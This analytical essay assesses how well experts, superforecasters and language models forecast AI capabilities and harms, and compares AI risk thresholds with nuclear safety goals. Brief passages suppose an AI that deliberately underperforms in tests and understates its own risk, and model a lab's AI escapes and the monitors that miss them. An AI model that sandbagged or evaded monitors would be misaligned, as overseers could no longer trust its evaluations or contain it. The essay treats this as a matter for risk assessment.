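Analysts can ask specialists, generalist forecasters with good tournament records, or language models to estimate the risk from AI. Each group now has some track record on AI. Most of it comes from forecasts of what AI systems can do, which are usually easy to check within a few years. Very few forecasts of harm have reached the date when they can be checked.

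### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants answered 172 questions on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to the Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, they included superforecasters and experts on these risks.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores forecasts on the 38 questions whose answers are now known. Four questions were about how well AI would do at mathematics, academic knowledge and reading. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

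| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (academic knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. All four questions depend on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to a single observation, which favours the experts by a factor of two to four. Multiplying the probabilities in each column would favour the experts by a factor of about 65, but that would be valid only if the questions were independent.

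The experts may also have done better because specialists expect more progress in their own field than outsiders do. Experts were also more optimistic than the superforecasters about green technology, which made them less accurate. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters predicted $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50.

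Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than the public. However, individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Institute attributes this partly to questions about slow-moving quantities and unlikely events. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but there was still no evidence that it beat extending the trend. Anyone who convenes an AI panel should therefore check whether its forecasts are more accurate than a simple trend line.

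### A standing panel

The Institute now also surveys a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, every month. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that roughly half of the variation in the panel's combined forecasts comes from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. If the distributions are roughly normal, the combined distribution is therefore about 1.4 times as wide as a typical expert's. A report that gives only the median expert's range leaves out much of the uncertainty.

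In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI system's score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. After the survey closed in December, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

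This example is weaker than it looks. A reader of the post pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved 5 of 15 problems, a sample so small that its underlying success rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 percent. The test's organisers also renew the problems regularly, and a lower score on a later set would not lower the answer to the forecasting question.

A similar example comes from METR, which estimates the longest software task, measured in human working time, that an AI system can complete 80 percent of the time. When the Forecasting Research Institute began a survey on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, at 3.1 hours, on 8 May, while the survey was still open.

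The experts expected task length to grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in eight months, which means doubling about every seven months. Reaching eight hours from there takes only another 1.2 doublings, but the median expert did not expect eight-hour tasks until 2030, and the median superforecaster gave 2028. So the experts apparently expected progress to slow sharply after 2026. That may still happen, but an analyst who uses their forecasts should ask why they expect it.

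The panel's forecasts of artificial general intelligence will take much longer to check. The Institute defines it as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation at a limited cost. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

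Forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI's test scores would rise, but they overestimated how much AI would help people in a laboratory. Assuming that AI will advance sooner than experts say is therefore a reasonable correction for test scores, but not for all of AI's effects.

### Forecasts of an epidemic

Biology is the best field for comparing forecasts of capability with forecasts of harm. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reported the views of 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 generalist forecasters. More than half of the experts said they knew both fields. Participants estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, first without any assumptions and then assuming various hypothetical AI capabilities and safeguards.

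| What the experts assumed | Median estimate for the year |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards, AI companies would have to stop users from getting around their models' restrictions, and suppliers of synthetic genetic material would have to screen customers and orders. The generalists gave similar answers about AI capabilities.

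Most participants thought that AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 did so by April 2025, within months of the survey. Their forecasts of capability were therefore at least five years too late, but we can't judge from this whether 1.5 percent was a good estimate of the risk once AI had the capability.

It does create a puzzle about the 0.3 percent. If one person held all these views, the unconditional estimate would be an average of the estimates with and without the capability:

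$$0.3 = 1.5\,q + r\,(1-q),$$

where $q$ is the probability that AI passes the test in time and $r$ is the percentage risk if it does not. Since $r$ cannot be negative, $q$ is at most 0.2. Once AI has passed the test, that person should raise the estimate to 1.5 percent.

However, when the Institute surveyed another panel some months after o3's result, the median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3 percent, even though the new question also counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion of damage. The panels had different members, and some in the second may not have known about o3. People may also overstate how much a piece of news would change their minds when an interviewer asks about it in isolation. If so, analysts should trust conditional estimates less than unconditional ones, which would be a problem for models of AI misuse because they consist mostly of conditional estimates.

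Events will not soon show which estimate is right. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 97 percent if the annual risk is 0.3 percent, and 86 percent if it is 1.5 percent. Ten years without one would therefore raise the odds that the lower estimate is right, rather than the higher one, by a factor of only 1.13.

### A trial with 153 novices

Researchers can test some of the steps that lead to harm. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes a randomised trial run by Active Site, a non-profit that studies AI and biology. In summer 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that stand in for the work of producing a virus. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the leading AI models of the time, without their safety filters. The staff who assessed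 the results did not know which group each participant was in.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have made novices anywhere from much less likely to more than twice as likely to succeed.

Other results looked better for AI. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, and more of its members got through nearly every intermediate stage. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That is probably the best single estimate from the trial, but the team planned the analysis only after seeing the data.

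Before the results were known, the Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median predictions in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
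| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

The virologists' predicted success rates were the furthest from the results, perhaps because people who do a job every day forget how hard it is for a beginner. But the panels were small, and the differences between them could be due to chance. The virologists also expected the smallest proportional benefit from AI, and their predicted ratio was the closest to the measured one. All three predicted ratios lie inside the trial's interval, so the trial doesn't refute the forecast that AI would double the success rate, although it does refute the forecast that 27 percent of the AI group would succeed.

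Inaccurate expectations also weakened the trial. The team had assumed success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, and recruited enough people to detect a difference of that size. Given the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

### What a measured uplift can correct

Even an inconclusive trial can substantially lower an elicited estimate and narrow its range. Suppose an analyst had put the forecasters' ratio of 2.3 into a risk model, with a 95 percent range from a third of that value to three times it. For the core tasks, the trial's statistical model gives 1.3, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. If both estimates are roughly lognormal, the analyst can average their logarithms, weighting each by the inverse of its variance. The trial gets about three quarters of the weight, and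 the combined estimate is 1.5, with a range from about 0.9 to 2.6.

A trial can also show that an assumption is unlikely. For the lone attacker in Righetti's example, *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that the annual chance of an epidemic might rise from 0.15 to 1.0 percent if AI also helped plan the attack. That figure assumes that AI enables an extra 10 percent of science graduates to make the virus. In the trial, the difference between the groups was somewhere from about 10 points in favour of the internet group to 7 points in favour of the AI group. A 10-point increase therefore looks unlikely with mid-2025 AI models, at least for novices who have eight weeks.

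The trial's result corrects only the factor it measured. The organisers provided the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, so the trial did not measure how many people would attempt an attack, whether they could get what they needed, or how much harm would follow. It also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who can tell when an AI system's advice is wrong. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that AI gave novices substantial help with biology problems on a computer, so the result of one kind of test may not apply to another.

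The factor may also have changed since. One of the trial's authors, in a post for METR (2026), says companies launched four new leading AI models while the trial was running. He also thinks such trials may underestimate what people could do with AI after more practice. For example, two fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image for the AI to examine. But Hong and colleagues found no sign that heavier users did better. He proposes running two trials a year to check whether cheaper tests still predict how much AI helps people. This trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year.

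Learning the results changed forecasts of harm only a little. Of the 65 people who answered the Institute's second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of a large human-caused outbreak, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it, and the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. The small change makes sense if novices with AI account for only part of the risk, particularly since the question also covered laboratory accidents. When Parry and colleagues asked the forecasters to imagine a later trial in which 25 percent succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it, the median rose to 0.7 percent.

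### Language models as forecasters

SaferAI's human panel covered only one cyber scenario in full, and language models simulated the experts for the other eight. Murray and colleagues explain that few people know both AI and the particular field of risk, and that analysts should compare the models' answers with those of human experts before using them. Agreement on the shared scenario would show that a language model can imitate a panel, but the panel's accuracy was unknown. It would also be weak evidence about the model's estimates for state espionage, which were partly distorted by the simulated experts' narrow ranges.

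Forecasting competitions provide better evidence because the answers become known. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with AI systems on the site Metaculus. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals beat a team of the best AI systems by 20 points per question. Their lead fell to 1.25 points by spring 2026 and to 0.26 in the summer, which could easily be chance. In September an AI system won the site's seasonal cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

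The Forecasting Research Institute runs a separate test, ForecastBench. In July it found that AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters, according to De Neufville (2026) in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. De Neufville works with a company that builds such systems. Good Judgment, which sells the forecasts of human superforecasters, has the opposite interest, but its objection is fair. In *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, it points out that the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems answered different ones later, so the comparison depends on an adjustment for the questions' difficulty.

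Even this progress came earlier than superforecasters expected. In a survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the human score on ForecastBench by 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. Five months later, AI had matched the human score but not clearly exceeded it.

Analysts who want to use AI forecasters still have to choose them carefully. In Wilson's summer results, a team of all 274 AI systems scored 12 points worse per question than the professionals, while the ten best nearly matched them.

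The questions in a risk model also differ from those in a tournament. SaferAI asks how likely attackers would be to succeed if they had a certain AI system. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post based on conversations at the Institute, reports that about a year earlier the Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at such conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The people interviewed expected gradual improvement, and thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions. This is a second-hand account of tests on older systems.

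### AI systems judging AI risk

A language model learns from what people have written, including experts' opinions about AI. If experts have underestimated the pace of progress, a language model may well repeat the mistake, so its agreement with them adds little evidence. For the same reason, agreement among the eight European teams that shared a fault tree added little evidence.

Running one language model several times as different "experts" adds even less. If the errors in any two answers have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ answers are worth only

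$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With ten simulated experts and a correlation of 0.8, that is about 1.2. An analyst who treated them as ten separate people would report far too narrow a range.

The circularity is more serious if the estimate helps decide whether a company may release an AI system. A system that deliberately underperforms in tests could also understate its own risk when asked. Using another developer's AI to make the estimate reduces this danger, but the two systems may overlook the same risks because they learned from much of the same text.

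Language models have a large advantage over human experts, who get tired. Cooke's experts typically answer about ten calibration questions, but a language model can answer thousands. Developers can also give a model only the information available before a certain date and ask it to predict what happened next. This works if the events happened after the model's training data ends, since otherwise it may have memorized the answers.

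### Questions with answers within a year

Analysts could use Cooke's classical model to score human experts and language models on the same calibration questions, such as these:

| Question | What it tests |
|---|---|
| What is the longest task, at 80 percent success, that METR will report for any AI system nine months from now? | AI capability |
| In how many of 1,000 runs will a named AI agent complete a given attack on a simulated network? | AI capability in a realistic setting |
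| If researchers repeat the laboratory trial with current AI, how many people in each group will finish? | Help to novices |
| What share of outside testers' attempts will get past a named safeguard? | Protection |
| How many critical safety incidents will developers report under New York's law in its first six months? | Accidents and near misses |
| How many ransomware victims will a named security company count next quarter? | Actual harm |

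Parry and colleagues have collected forecasts for a repeat of the trial. The median forecast was that 7 percent of the AI group would succeed in 2026 and 11 percent in 2030. In a group of 77, 7 percent is about five people, and chance alone could easily make it two or nine. The organisers would need a much larger trial to tell those two forecasts apart, so no panel should depend on this question alone.

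Capability questions are the easiest to write, but fifteen of them mostly test a panel on one thing, the pace of AI progress. All four of the tournament's AI questions came out higher than people expected. The classical model assumes the questions are independent, so one wrong belief about the pace could give an otherwise careful expert a very poor score. It would be better to ask only a few questions of each kind and to add some about past data the experts have not seen. The organisers should also score a simple extension of the trend as if it were another member of the panel.

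Good scores would show that people know how uncertain they are about AI over the next year, but not that they can judge how steps in an attack depend on one another or tell whether the risk model has left something out. The scores might also go out of date quickly, because someone who understands today's AI systems may misjudge the next ones.

Accuracy is even more weakly linked to beliefs about rare disasters. In the 2022 tournament, the Institute found no significant correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about long-term risk. It found a similar result among the forecasters who predicted the laboratory trial. The 15 most accurate put the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.18 percent, compared with 0.3 percent for the whole group. Even among those 15, the middle half of the estimates ranged from 0.01 to 0.725 percent, a factor of more than 70.

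## What estimated risks are used to decide

Good forecasters differ by a factor of 70, and whether that matters depends on how their estimates are used. People use risk estimates to find neglected hazards, rank safeguards, compare designs and declare a risk acceptable. An estimate that is far too inaccurate to show that a risk is acceptable can still reveal a hazard.

### What a tenfold error changes

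To find a neglected hazard, an analyst only has to show that it is not negligible. WASH-1400 identified station blackout, in which a plant loses all its alternating current, as an important route to a core melt. That conclusion did not depend on an exact frequency, but Bartel notes that the NRC did not issue a rule on station blackout until 1988. *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?* (Apostolakis, 2003) describes a similar finding at an incinerator for chemical weapons in Tooele, Utah. During construction, analysts found that vapour from the weapons could build up and ignite in an airlock. The operators added a vent and limited how long anything could stay there.

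Ranking safeguards takes more accuracy, but often less than people expect. The imaginary AI laboratory has four escapes a year, a 0.2 chance that its monitors miss each one, and a 0.05 chance that outside defenders then fail to prevent serious harm. It can either buy monitors that miss half as many escapes or strengthen the test environment, which cuts escapes to three a year. The monitors would halve the expected number of serious harms, while the stronger environment would cut it by a quarter. This ranking holds even if the 0.05 is a guess and the true figure is 0.5, because the error multiplies the risk under both options by ten.

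| | Accidents per year, as estimated | Accidents per year, in truth |
|---|---|---|
| No new safeguard | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| Better monitors | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Stronger test environment | 0.03 | 0.3 |

The monitors prevent twice as many accidents in both columns, because the error multiplies every figure by the same factor of ten. But if a regulator sets a limit of one accident in 20 years, or 0.05 a year, the laboratory passes on its estimate even though its true risk is eight times the limit.

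The ranking is less reliable when an error affects only one option. Suppose the laboratory could also prevent theft of its model, and estimates that such theft causes 0.01 accidents a year. Preventing theft then looks half as useful as buying the monitors. If the theft estimate alone is ten times too low, preventing theft is actually five times as useful as buying the monitors. The laboratory also needs a roughly correct total to decide whether a safeguard is worth its price. If an accident costs $1 billion, the monitors save an estimated $20 million a year, which justifies spending $10 million. If the total were ten times too high, they would save only $2 million a year.

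Comparisons between designs have a similar weakness when different analysts make the estimates. In *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies: Failing the Grade* (2000), the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry, compared two Tennessee plants with the same design and owner. Analysts originally calculated that Watts Bar was about 13 times more likely than Sequoyah to have an accident. After some recalculation, the estimate fell to only twice as likely. The plants may differ somewhat, but much of the original gap probably came from the analyses.

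A single team can avoid some of this by applying the same assumptions to both designs, but it still can't assume that both have the same number of undiscovered faults. New rockets and the early Space Shuttle were often several times riskier than analysts could have known, so a new reactor that looks ten times safer than an old one may be a much smaller improvement.

### The safety goals of 1986

In its 1979 statement on WASH-1400, the NRC warned against using absolute values of risk "uncritically". After Three Mile Island, it nevertheless began trying to define numerically how safe a reactor should be. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in August 2025, traces this work from its advisory committee's first proposal in 1980. That proposal set two numbers for each kind of risk, a goal and a higher limit beyond which the risk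 was unacceptable. It also counted one accident with many early deaths as worse than many accidents with one death each.

Under the policy the NRC adopted in 1986, a nuclear plant should add no significant risk to the life and health of people nearby, and society's risk from nuclear power should be no greater than its risk from other ways of generating electricity. Two health objectives made this measurable. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk from all other accidents. For people within 10 miles, the risk of a fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk from all other causes.

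Later guidance for new designs translates these objectives into 5 in 10 million a year for prompt deaths and 2 in a million for cancers. Calculating either figure requires a model of the weather, the population and any evacuation as well as the reactor, so the NRC also wanted simpler targets for the plant itself. Its staff settled on a core damage frequency below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year and, for existing reactors, a frequency of large early releases of radioactivity below 1 in 100,000. A plant that just meets the second target also meets the objective for prompt deaths if a release kills an average neighbour no more than 5 percent of the time:

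$$10^{-5} \times 0.05 = 5 \times 10^{-7}.$$

An earlier attempt to derive such a target had failed. The 1986 policy proposed that large releases of any kind should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. When the staff tried to define a large release, they found that this limit was several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives it was supposed to represent, and they abandoned the effort in 1993.

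### A benchmark without the force of law

The NRC included the 1 in 10,000 figure for core melts in a trial version of the policy in 1983 but left it out in 1986. In a 1990 memorandum, the commissioners called it "a very useful subsidiary benchmark" for judging regulations, but said that PRA results were too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. In 2000, the staff proposed adding the figure to the policy. Travers (2001), in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, submitted a draft acknowledging that the policy "was not a regulation". The commissioners declined to issue it, and the policy has not changed since 1986.

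A plant therefore does not break the law merely by having an estimated core damage frequency of 1 in 5,000. The NRC presumes that a plant is adequately safe if it complies with the regulations, most of which concern equipment, testing and margins. The NRC can demand more when new information reveals an unexpected danger.

The benchmark still affects NRC decisions about individual plants. To require an improvement beyond adequate protection, the NRC generally has to show that the improvement would increase safety substantially and justify its cost. A cut in core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 or more clearly counts as substantial. A plant with an estimated frequency of 1 in 20,000 can't achieve a cut that large. Smaller cuts can still qualify, but a low estimate makes further demands harder to justify. When the owner of a plant above the benchmark asks to change its licence conditions, the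 NRC expects the change to leave the risk the same or reduce it.

In this approach, which the NRC calls "risk-informed", officials consider the numbers together with engineering judgement, safety margins and independent layers of protection. In a "risk-based" system, they would decide by the numbers alone. Apostolakis, who served on the NRC's advisory committee, insists that responsible organisations never use risk assessments that way. The traditional requirements cover problems that analysts model badly or not at all, such as software faults, manufacturing errors, a poor safety culture and wrong actions by operators during an accident.

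He also describes the order in which industries come to trust the method. Engineers are sceptical at first, then use it to find dangers they had missed, and only later use it to relax rules that contribute little to safety. US nuclear regulation took from 1975 to 1998 to reach the last stage. The order makes sense because people can die if an analyst wrongly dismisses a danger, whereas a false alarm usually wastes money.

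### New nuclear rules in 2025 and 2026

The NRC is now giving risk assessment a larger role. An executive order of May 2025 required it to rewrite its regulations, and in March 2026 the commissioners approved Part 53, an optional route to a reactor licence that Campbell (2026) describes in *Navigating Nuclear*. PRA mostly supplements fixed requirements under the older rules, but in Part 53 it is central to classifying equipment and planning for emergencies. Part 53 applicants also propose their own risk measures and targets.

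Some fixed limits remain. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) says designers must still keep the radiation dose at the site boundary below 25 rem over two hours for a set of specified accidents. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, however, the NRC dropped the requirement for a separate study of aircraft impacts because it decided the broader risk assessments made one unnecessary. The NRC therefore relies more on those assessments, even though the probability of a crash is especially hard to estimate because a crash can be deliberate.

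The NRC did not use the new rule to settle what counts as safe enough. The Breakthrough Institute, which wants more reliance on risk and performance, criticises the rule in its analysis *Part 53* for setting no single standard and for referring to the 1986 health objectives without making them law. Applicants gain flexibility, but two companies could choose different measures, which would make their designs harder to compare.

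In July 2026 the NRC proposed further risk-informed alternatives to fixed requirements for other plants. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the chairman hoped for a final version around the end of the year. The executive order had told the agency to consider setting a radiation dose below which exposure would count as safe. Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) reports that the NRC concluded that month that the science did not support such a dose. The agency kept legal limits on doses, which can be useful even if nothing changes abruptly when someone exceeds them.

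### What AI rules ask for

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring estimates like those in a PRA. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. For the most advanced models, as Jackson and colleagues explain, signatories agree to model risks, building on scenarios of how harm could occur, and to estimate the "probability and severity of harm". They can give the estimate in numbers, such as a range of percentages and a range of damage in euros, or in words, such as a "moderate" risk.

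To decide whether a risk is acceptable, signatories to the code normally define tiers by what a model can do. They may add risk estimates to these tiers but don't have to. They must also leave a safety margin, much as engineers do. The code therefore requires a judgement about probability but doesn't set a maximum.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the AI carries out without meaningful human oversight; or an AI escaping its developer's or user's control. The law doesn't specify how probable a risk must be to count as material.

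Many existing estimates don't match SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. SaferAI's ransomware model, for example, adds up a year's damage from many attacks. Criminals direct the AI themselves in these attacks, and most of the attacks cause far less than $1 billion in damage, so a developer could not use the total to show whether it faces a catastrophic risk under the law. Large developers have to publish a framework that explains how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the framework doesn't have to include any probabilities.

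Companies have mostly taken that option. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* found in 2025 that published estimates of risk were largely limited to measurements of capability. Touzet and colleagues object that such measurements are inputs to a risk model and can't show how much harm to expect. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 describes severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It sets thresholds for the capabilities that could lead to such harm, but no maximum annual probability of the harm itself. In a pilot report in October 2025, Anthropic described the risk that its models would sabotage its work and contribute to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not completely negligible", which readers could take to mean anything from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million.

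### Should AI risk have a numerical limit?

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung argue that companies should state how much risk is too much, for example as a maximum increase in the chance that criminals cause a certain amount of damage. Companies would use this limit to help set capability thresholds and then rely mainly on those thresholds, because the authors consider current risk estimates too unreliable for comparing each new model directly with the limit.

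Suppose a government decides that AI may add at most 1 in 1,000 to the annual chance of some disaster, and about ten groups try to cause it each year. The government can then allow AI to raise each group's chance of success by at most 1 in 10,000. Suppose experts estimate that a model able to do task A would raise that chance by 1 in 20,000, and a model able to do the harder task B would raise it by 1 in 2,000. The developer then needs stronger safeguards before its models can do task B, and it can test whether a model can do task B without making a new risk estimate for every release. The NRC's benchmark for core damage similarly replaces a calculation of deaths with an easier one.

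The best argument for this approach is that every capability threshold already contains a judgement about acceptable risk, and critics can challenge that judgement only if the developer states it. But any error in the estimates behind a capability threshold makes the threshold wrong too. If the experts' figures are ten times too low, the developer should have strengthened its safeguards before its models could do task A. The NRC's failed target for large releases shows that even specialists can derive a limit that doesn't match its purpose.

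By contrast, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. A forecaster can justify a probability with similar past events or a well-tested theory, they argue, but neither exists for this event. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, and nobody can check whether a forecaster is good at judging an event that has never happened. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that when a government restricts people's freedom, it should give reasons those people can examine, which it can't do by citing an unexplained 5 percent chance of extinction.

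The 2022 tournament supports part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, since forecasters' accuracy on resolved questions showed no clear link to their estimates of long-term risk. But the argument is much weaker against an estimate of how often novices complete a laboratory task, because researchers can measure that. It is harder to judge how far the argument applies to estimates that combine measured steps with others that nobody has observed, such as an estimate of deaths from an AI-assisted epidemic.

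Apostolakis had already answered a general form of the objection in 2003, arguing that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone calculates a risk, and that someone still has to decide. That is a good reason to analyse the risk, though not necessarily to reduce it to one figure. A government can also choose measures, such as requiring developers to report incidents, that look worthwhile whether the chance of disaster is 0.1 or 10 percent.

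Jackson and colleagues (2026) still favour quantitative models but want them combined with independent testing. They also discuss limits modelled on the treaties against chemical and biological weapons, which prohibit certain conduct however unlikely it is to cause harm. Such limits require no estimate of the chance of a catastrophe, but they suit a clear act, such as building a weapon, better than a general-purpose AI model that might help somebody build one.

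### Who makes the estimate and who checks it

The Atomic Energy Commission wanted WASH-1400 to reassure the public, and NASA's managers estimated much lower risks than its engineers did. An AI developer that estimates the risk of its own product has a similar interest in a low figure. Touzet and colleagues suggest that developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. Setting the limit first matters because a company that already knows its estimate can choose a limit just above it.

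Apostolakis argues that nobody should base a decision on a risk assessment that independent experts have not reviewed. Independent review is harder in AI because a detailed model of a biological attack could help an attacker. Jackson and colleagues recommend tiered disclosure, in which the public might see the main assumptions and results while approved reviewers see everything. Those reviewers would need the right to test the developer's models and to publish their disagreements.

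Reviewers also need expertise and independence, which even an established regulator can lose. NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the agency had lost its "very senior, most experienced folks", according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. The executive order behind the new rules also set a goal of quadrupling nuclear capacity by 2050 and pressed the NRC to consider economic benefits, as Power Magazine's *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026) reports. So the agency is giving more weight to applicants' risk assessments with fewer experienced people to check them.

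Even an honest risk estimate can falsely reassure people if it leaves out an important harm. The NRC's safety goals cover deaths but not contaminated land. Its staff pointed out in 1997 that Chernobyl had shown how much contamination can matter, and the question came up again after Fukushima. In 2013 the commissioners chose to update the cost-benefit guidance and leave the goals unchanged. A reactor can therefore meet both health objectives even if an accident would make a large area uninhabitable.

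Whether a risk is judged acceptable can also depend on whether the median or the mean is compared with the limit. Suppose the AI laboratory's estimate of 0.04 accidents a year is the median of a lognormal distribution with a 90 percent range from 0.004 to 0.4. The median is below the limit of 0.05, but the mean is about 0.11, more than twice the limit, and there is a 44 percent chance that the true frequency is above the limit. The NRC's policy uses means, so the laboratory would fail under it.

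A regulator could go further and require 95 percent confidence that the risk is below the limit. With the same relative uncertainty, the laboratory would need a median of 0.005, or one accident in 200 years. If it claimed to know the frequency within a factor of three, a median of about 0.017, or one in 60 years, would be enough. This rule would encourage laboratories to collect better evidence, but also to overstate their confidence, so the auditors would have to check the width of the range as carefully as the estimate.
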